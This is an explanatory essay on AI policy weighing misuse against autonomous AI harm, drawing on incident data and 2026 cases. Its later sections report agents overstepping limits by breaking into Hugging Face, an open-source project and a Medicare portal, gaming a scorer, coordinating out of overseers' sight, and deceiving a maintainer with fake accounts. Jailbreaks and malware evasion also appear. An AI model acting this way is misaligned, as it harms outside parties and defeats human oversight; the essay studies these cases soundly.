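# Do AI safety institutes and AI regulation reduce risk if most harm comes from misuse?

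## What is the disagreement about?

People who work on AI policy disagree about which of the harms AI can cause deserve the most money and political attention. Since 2023 a number of governments have founded safety institutes, which test advanced AI models, and a few have begun to write binding rules for the companies that build them. Critics object that these governments are preparing for an unlikely danger, AI systems that act on their own, while most of the harm comes from people who use AI to defraud, blackmail or humiliate others. They think the effort should go to fighting fraud, sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people), cybercrime and similar problems. Even if the critics are right about where most of the harm comes from, their recommendation could be mistaken.

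### Kinds of harm

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a man might clone a teenager's voice with an AI tool, phone the boy's grandmother and ask her for bail money. The tool works as its maker designed it, and only the caller intends harm.

Autonomous harm is harm from an action that an AI system took without anyone asking for it. It arises mostly with agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal and use tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in with it and deletes another department's archive. This lowers the bill, but nobody asked the agent to use the password or delete the archive.

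Loss of control is the extreme case of autonomous harm, in which people can no longer stop or correct the system. For example, copies of an agent might run on rented servers in a dozen countries and start two more whenever engineers shut one down. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the abilities to cause it.

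Ordinary failure covers error, bias and over-reliance. For example, a hospital chatbot might tell a patient to take the wrong dose, a hiring program might rank women lower because past managers did, or a radiologist might stop looking closely at scans the software has marked as clear. In each case the system attempts the task people gave it, but it does the task badly or people trust the result too much.

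The line between ordinary failure and autonomous harm is not sharp. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote for Google DeepMind, separates the two by what the system knew. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as a system causing harm without knowing that the harm would follow. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. It is hard to establish what a machine knows, and Shah and colleagues concede that they use a very expansive notion of knowledge. Asking whether anyone requested the action is easier, but some cases remain doubtful because an agent with a vague instruction can do many things that its user neither requested nor ruled out.

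Some cases fall under two definitions. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to break into a furniture shop's network and copy the customer list. The agent does so, then finds a connection to the shop's delivery contractor and locks the contractor's computers. Those computers also schedule deliveries for a hospital pharmacy, which doesn't receive its insulin. The theft of the list is misuse, while the missing insulin is autonomous harm because the criminal never asked for it, although it would not have happened without the crime. Someone who has to record each incident under a single category will probably choose misuse, and enough such choices would raise the share of harm that misuse appears to cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who bears primary responsibility, allows for such cascades. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned system recruits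 a malicious person to help smuggle out its parameters.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three categories:

- Malicious use takes in scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions take in both unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and here the experts discuss effects on jobs and on human autonomy, over-reliance included.

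These categories put an AI system that recommends the wrong dose of a drug under the same heading as an AI agent that people cannot control, although the remedies have little in common. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included, because it covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### Institutes, regulation and direct action

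A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to block them. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (Sifted, *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, 2023). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British body three jobs: evaluating models, doing research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also said the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The British body has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both need developers' consent to test unreleased models. By May 2026 all five major American developers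 had agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, 2026). In September the White House sought an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tests them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

Regulation of AI developers means binding rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or protect the model from theft. They may also require safeguards, which are measures the developer takes to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusal, monitoring or account bans. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should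 refuse. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, while a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities, described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), is not regulation in this sense because it is voluntary. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as those for "high-risk applications" in the EU's AI Act, don't count either, because they depend on what a system does and apply whether or not the underlying model is powerful.

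Direct action against misuse targets the offence. For example, a parliament makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, police trace a fraudster, a bank holds back a suspicious transfer, or a website takes down deepfake images. *AI regulation needs a light touch*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the law should target what criminals do and the harm they cause, not the AI itself. Some direct measures also build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model the attacker used. Resilience matters particularly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

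Regulation and direct action overlap where a law restricts developers in order to stop criminals. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, argue that some misuse warrants restricting AI capabilities themselves, for instance by limiting who may access certain models.

### The argument and its missing steps

Stripped down, the argument has one premise and one conclusion:

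- Premise: most harm from AI comes from misuse.
- Conclusion: governments should therefore move money and political effort from safety institutes and the regulation of AI developers to direct action against misuse.

"Most harm" can mean at least four different things here.

- Most incidents so far. This is a count of cases. A thousand scams that took $200 each outnumber one runaway agent that cost an insurer $5 million.
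- Most damage so far. This adds up the losses, and in the same example the ranking flips, because the scams took $200,000 between them.
- Most expected future damage. This multiplies the damage of each possible event by its probability. A yearly chance of one in a thousand of losing $1 trillion weighs as much as a certain loss of $1 billion, and may leave no trace in any record before it happens.
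- Most damage that extra effort could prevent. This asks about the marginal effect, the change in risk that one more unit of spending or effort would produce.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. Incident registers help count cases but are much less useful for the rest. Even the damage so far is hard to measure, because a fraudster who would have sent the same email without AI adds a case to the register but causes no extra harm. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available help, and few incident records could show it.

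A different difficulty with forecasts of future damage is that "misuse" may change its meaning between premise and conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* names engineered pathogens as the weapon of most concern. A reader who fears that AI will help a small group start a pandemic may well accept that most expected damage comes from misuse. That reader still has a reason to reject the conclusion, because fraud squads and deepfake laws do nothing about pandemics, whereas testing models for dangerous biological abilities might. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists biosecurity, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons, as a focus of CAISI's evaluations.

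The conclusion depends on the claim about preventable damage, as some invented figures show. Suppose misuse of AI costs a country $10 billion a year, autonomous harm costs it an expected $1 billion, and the government has another $10 million to spend. Spending the money on police and bank checks would prevent 0.2% of the misuse, or $20 million. Spending it on testing models would prevent 3% of the autonomous harm, or $30 million, so testing would be the better use of the money even though misuse does more damage. If testing prevented only 1% of the autonomous harm, or $10 million, police and bank checks would prevent twice as much damage. The relative size of the two problems therefore does not determine where the money would prevent more harm, because the larger problem may cost more to reduce.

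The conclusion also depends on institutes and regulation doing little about misuse. Even at the more pessimistic figure of $10 million, testing comes out ahead again if the testers also find jailbreaks, the developers close them, and misuse falls by 0.15% as a result. That reduction is worth another $15 million, which puts testing ahead by $25 million to $20 million. In this case the premise works against the conclusion, because the larger the share of harm that comes from misuse, the more a slight reduction in misuse is worth, whether a fraud squad or a safety institute brings it about.

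Misuse was part of the institutes' purpose from the start. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists misuse by non-state actors and "rogue AI" among the four main risks that delegates discussed at Bletchley. The UK government's founding paper listed both help for malicious actors and loss of control as things to test. Some measures address both dangers. Shah and colleagues, for example, plan to use monitoring and access limits against both criminals and misaligned models. But a plan to test for misuse is weak evidence that such work has reduced it in practice.

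### Who holds which view

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argues for an early version of the premise, that any harm people fear from a rogue AI is far more likely to come, and to come sooner, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This claim covers negligent and reckless users as well as malicious ones, so it is easier to defend than one about misuse alone. Another fast.ai essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), favours regulating high-risk applications and requiring disclosure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

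CSIS recounts that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, raised a different complaint during the Bletchley summit. She asked whether being thrown off a health plan by a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for an elderly patient. The harm in her example comes from ordinary failure rather than misuse, so moving money from safety institutes to fraud policing would not help the patient.

Others take both misuse and autonomous harm seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counts "autonomy risks" and two kinds of misuse among the main concerns about powerful AI, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider both potentially catastrophic and add that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.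 Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, report that some experts find loss of control implausible while others think it could end in human extinction.

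## Is most recorded harm from AI caused by misuse?

People intended the harm in about half of publicly recorded AI incidents, and most of those incidents were fraud. This supports a weaker claim than the critics' premise that most harm comes from misuse. It is unknown whether misuse has also done most of the damage, because severity ratings are unreliable and much harm goes unrecorded.

### How an incident gets on the record

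Counts of harm from AI usually come from the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative launched in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors review it. The editors merge stories about the same event into one entry (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026), so forty articles about one cloned-voice fraud count as one incident.

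Some entries in the database document one harm, while others follow press stories that bundle many related cases, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. An editor could reasonably record that whole episode as one entry, the same as a single fraudulent phone call. The database also includes near misses, which harmed nobody.

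Because the entries follow no common structure, it is hard to see patterns in them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to solve this. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how a language model reads the reports on 1,600 incidents from the database and sorts each incident in several ways:

- The cause: who or what was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release.
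- The domain: one of seven broad areas of risk, such as discrimination or malicious actors, which divide into 24 subdomains.
- The severity: a rating for each of ten types of harm, physical harm among them.

Suppose a man clones a boy's voice and asks the boy's grandmother for bail money. The incident would be classified as intentional, caused by a human, and after the AI system's release. Its domain would be malicious actors and its subdomain fraud.

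### What the counts show

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on its charts page that about half of all incidents were intentional. The largest of the seven domains is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its incidents involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The next largest domain covers unsafe, failing or limited AI systems.

A domain can be the largest of seven and still account for well under half of the incidents. The intentional half of the incidents also covers more than the crimes that critics want governments to fight. Hoffmann's examples of intended harm include cases that a fraud squad would not handle, such as military targeting systems and online marketplaces like Amazon India that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products.

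Misuse makes up a larger share of incidents in recent years. Cybernews, a cybersecurity publication, found deepfakes in 179 of the 346 incidents that the database logged for 2025 and fraud in 132, with 107 incidents involving both, according to the technology news site TechRound. That makes 204 separate incidents, or 59% of the year's total, before counting other kinds of misuse. Some deepfakes may not be malicious, but misuse probably still accounted for most of the 2025 incidents.

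The trend over time supports the same conclusion. Booth found that reports of malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Before 2023, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were the systems that appeared most often. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than those three combined.

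Hoffmann's own count, based on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database, found that most were unintentional. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other cause. This result probably differs from MIT's figure partly because Hoffmann sampled the database when it held about 1,200 incidents and recent deepfakes made up a smaller share of it. The difference may also come partly from Hoffmann's method, which was to treat incidents as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise and to allow several causes for one incident.

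### The unintentional half

Most of the other half of the incidents are ordinary failures, in which a system does its assigned task badly, rather than AI systems acting on their own. The database includes at least eleven cases in which faulty face recognition led to a wrongful arrest, and dozens of accidents involving cars with driver-assistance software. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them.

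Hoffmann sorts the ways in which AI causes harm into six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real women | Prohibiting the use |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Forum users cloning celebrities' voices for hateful messages | Limits on access and outputs |
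| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker compromises a system or gets round its safeguards | Jailbreaks that drew criminal instructions from ChatGPT | Backup checks in case one part fails |
| AI failures | A system errs, malfunctions or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after false face matches | Testing, standards and a way to appeal |
| Failures of human oversight | The people in charge miss or accept a system's error | Britain cancelling visas over a flawed cheating detector | Better design of the controls and warnings people rely on |
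| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where people deploy it | Starbucks staff getting erratic shifts from scheduling software | Assessing the effects before deployment |

The critics use "misuse" more broadly than it is used here, to include harm by design and many of the attacks. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. The harm counts as deliberate either way, but the remedy differs, because better safeguards on ChatGPT don't stop a developer who sells a nudity app.

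None of the six mechanisms is specific to autonomous harm. An agent that deleted an archive without instructions would probably count as an AI failure, as would a false face match. Sorting incidents by whether a person or an AI system was responsible wouldn't separate autonomous harm from other failures either, because the system would also be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The counts therefore can't give the ratio of misuse to autonomous harm, though the database probably contains far more cases of fraud than of agents acting without instructions.

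Hoffmann concludes that no single remedy addresses all these kinds of harm. Security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but not integration harm, and performance tests catch a system's errors but don't make its human supervisors more alert. This counts equally against putting all effort into fighting crime and against relying on safety institutes alone.

In the same study, Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model was, and that simple, single-purpose systems had caused many of the incidents. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would not have covered those systems, which gives the critics some support. But the study covers incidents up to 2025, many involving older technology, so it can't rule out harms that only stronger models make possible.

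### Which incidents did the most damage?

Counting cases gives a $200 theft the same weight as a death. A better test of whether most harm comes from misuse would be to count how many severe incidents were deliberate. The MIT tracker's charts let visitors select severe or catastrophic incidents and sort them by intent or by who was responsible. The written findings beside the charts don't include figures for severe incidents by cause, and there is good reason to be cautious about any figure the charts produce.

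The reason is a small validation study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents, including at least one from each domain. They rated the incidents separately, using only what the reports contained and following the same instructions given to the tracker's language model. They then discussed their differences and agreed on joint answers. The researchers compared eight language models against these answers.

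To measure agreement on severity, the study used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It squares the gap between two ratings, so that a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the total with the total expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

The two reviewers' severity ratings had a kappa of 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their disagreement was 69% as large as would be expected by chance.

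Several of the models matched the reviewers' joint answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but the reviewers agreed poorly on severity. The tracker's charts count an incident as severe from level 4 upwards, so if one expert rates a wrongful arrest 3 and another rates it 4, whether it counts as severe depends on whose rating is used. A model that agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other has the same problem.

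The study is too small to establish how reliable the severity ratings are. Its 100 ratings came from two people and covered only 10 incidents, and a larger study might find closer agreement. The results on cause were better, with every model comfortably exceeding the agreement between the reviewers when classifying who caused the harm, with what intent and when. The finding that about half of incidents are intentional is therefore better supported than a claim that misuse produces the worst ones.

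The category Cybernews called most severe consisted of 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in 2025 and did not include fraud. Some of the cases involved self-harm after a chatbot gave dangerous advice. One was the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after conversations with ChatGPT, although OpenAI rejects the claim that the chatbot encouraged it. In another, an IT professional testing a chatbot got it to produce instructions for murder. Because the category includes both a death and a test without a victim, the label is weak evidence of severity, but such deaths make it hard to assume that misuse causes the most severe harm.

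Comparing total damage doesn't show whether misuse causes most recorded harm either, because there is no agreed way to weigh a deportation or an extra year in prison against a stolen pension. Losses from the frauds in the 2025 entries range from $15,000, which a woman in Florida lost to an imitation of her daughter's voice, to £500,000, which a British widow lost to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa. Some failures that didn't involve misuse each affected thousands of people. The British cheating detector in Hoffmann's study flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. COMPAS, a criminal-risk score that American courts used for bail and sentencing, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.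 Hoffmann thinks it probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions in two years.

### What developers see

AI companies observe misuse that never makes the news. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is more than twice the total number of incidents that the AI Incident Database logged for 2025. A banned account may not have harmed anyone, but the gap suggests that a record built from news stories misses a lot of attempted misuse.

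Some of the operations behind such accounts are large. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its operators had AI agents test their malware against security software and rebuild it until the software no longer detected it. They also broke into a North African government authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

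In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in an espionage campaign. The AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the certification company AI CERTs. This method was new at the time, but by September 2026 Anthropic had found it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

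Attacks like these are often called autonomous, but they are still misuse. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

Google's researchers see a similar change. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who use language models to compare software before and after a security update, work out which weakness the update fixed, and build an attack on users who have not installed it yet. The whole process can run without a human, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale.

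OpenAI's cases show how much AI's contribution can vary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles, translate messages and forge documents. Some conversations suggested that the network held trafficked workers. The operation may have reached hundreds of targets, but OpenAI doesn't know the total losses and could not verify the scammers' references to victims losing thousands of dollars. In October the company banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Without AI, the centre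 might have run much the same campaign, though its reports might have been worse. Anthropic, by contrast, judges that the hacking campaigns it describes would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

These reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens, but poor evidence of its share of all harm from AI. The companies were looking for misuse, so a biased hiring program would never appear in the reports. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different steps. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may be invisible to every developer.

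Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. This could support Hoffmann's point that harm doesn't require the most capable AI, but Anthropic explains the Mythos result differently, saying that the model's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. If that is right, the absence of cases is partly due to the kind of protection that critics want to deprioritise.

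### What the counts miss

News coverage probably inflates misuse's share of recorded harm. Journalists favour striking stories and current controversies, so Hoffmann suspects that the database has too few dull cases, such as badly planned scheduling software, relative to misuse of generative AI. Harms that build up slowly may not appear at all. When students learn less because they rely on AI, or people's friendships suffer because of an AI companion, there is rarely an event for a newspaper to report. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise in incidents also partly reflects closer media attention to AI.

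Voluntary reporting makes the record even less complete, since journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of the coverage. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. These requirements exclude most frauds and most wrong decisions by an algorithm.

Incident counts also miss crimes in which nobody notices the AI, which causes an error in the opposite direction. A well-written scam email looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so the victim has no reason to report an AI incident. Even when AI use is obvious, it is often unclear whose tool was used. Booth found that the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press names Meta but not the tool that made the scam.

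In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*, Hultquist says we can now assume that AI has helped every hostile group's operations to some extent. If so, recording every use of AI would add nearly all organised hacking to the database as misuse of AI, including attacks that would have succeeded without AI.

Autonomous harm can stay hidden longer than fraud. A fraud victim can call the police or a reporter, but when an AI agent breaks into a computer system during a company's internal work, the company may be the only one that knows. According to Gizmodo, the company behind the AI agents in one 2026 incident had reportedly known about it for quite a while before others did. The database can't include an incident until someone discloses it, so the small number of autonomous incidents it contains is weak evidence that they are rare.

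## What have AI systems done without being told to?

In 2026, AI agents broke into outsiders' computer systems several times without being asked to. The three cases with the fullest public record are an attack on the company Hugging Face, an attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project during a British government test, and a breach of an Australian health statistics website. These cases show that AI agents can cause harm without being told to. However, the damage was small compared with that from deliberate crime, and most such cases occurred in tests with the usual safeguards switched off.

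### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research.

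OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and stay off the internet.

Many of the tasks were impossible. METR gives an estimate that 30 to 40% of the practice programs have no way in through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The attack grew out of these discussions in a few days:

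- On 8 July agents that were stuck found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal system that they all used to download software. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- Within four hours they had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, recounts.
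- Some agents read the research paper behind the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer.
- On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon about 700 agents were attacking the company, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

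The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Any of these agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flag it was already able to produce.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. They used another firm's customer account as a base for the attack. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

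The agents write out their reasoning as they work, and METR found that they often described the attack as outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and that other agents were attacking anyway, and concluded that it should continue. A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it considered the email manipulation of a real person. But no agent alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that had considered doing so.

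Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, traced the attack to its agents the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the main attack began. Someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier, because one of its teams had seen in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, but testing resumed and the agents found a new way to communicate within days.

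METR's account has weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. By agreement, the investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators spent six days on site with about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. This makes the findings about motives less certain, but OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed the break-in itself.

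### The British test

The second case happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

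AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. There were none in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they shouldn't be counted as separate incidents.

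That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose software anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, then used accounts for several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to other real people. Separately, an agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

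The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

AISI's own security staff found the problem on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour, and AISI published its findings on 4 August. General network monitoring raised the alarm, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test while it ran.

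AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look unsolvable within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders over the internet, because it hadn't thought this necessary. But agents behaved this way in some runs even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Deceiving a stranger also doesn't seem like an implied part of an exercise on a simulated network.

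### Did the model know its target was real?

One innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise. AISI and Anthropic tested this by replaying the incident. In a replay, researchers restart the model many times from a chosen point in the record of a run and see what it does. They can also change the information the model is given to see whether its behaviour changes.

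AISI published its results on 23 October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers repeatedly told it that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When they asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and then attacked anyway. Its written reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, which AISI interpreted as a way of justifying the attack.

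Missing information therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour. The model may have read the warning and not believed it. The replays were presumably staged, so its doubt would have been correct. Even so, the results make the case look more like what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm, than what they call a mistake.

Anthropic ran its own replays, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays all started from one point in a run that had led to an attack, so the 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack someone in an ordinary test. Fewer than a quarter of its original runs involved any unsanctioned action. The comparison between models is more useful because it indicates that models can behave very differently in the same situation depending on how their developers trained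 them.

Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising that they were in a test. If training is the reason, developers may be able to fix the problem as they develop new models, but if the models recognised the test, the lower rate is weak evidence about how they would act outside one. AISI also saw models other than Mythos 5 carry out the same kind of unauthorised attack in simulated tests.

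### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did little damage, but in one respect it is the most worrying of the three, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicines. On 18 June the agent tried to get figures from a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The site blocked some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent then got round the restrictions and opened files that were not public.

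These files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the site was separate from the main Medicare system. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, but their contents have not been made public. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The Australian government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The public learned of the breach two weeks later, when the government also announced an investigation. OpenAI said it spent the month between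 discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

In the other two cases, developers or testers had told agents to hack something, and the agents hacked the wrong thing. In this case, nobody had told the agent to hack anything. Its task was to look up government statistics, the kind of job that ordinary customers give to agents every day. However, the agent was working in a company's internal test, and it is unclear which safeguards were active.

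### How often does this happen?

Anthropic has made the largest published search for such cases. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This false information makes the cases easier to excuse than the British one.

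Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found the fourth in a set of records that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

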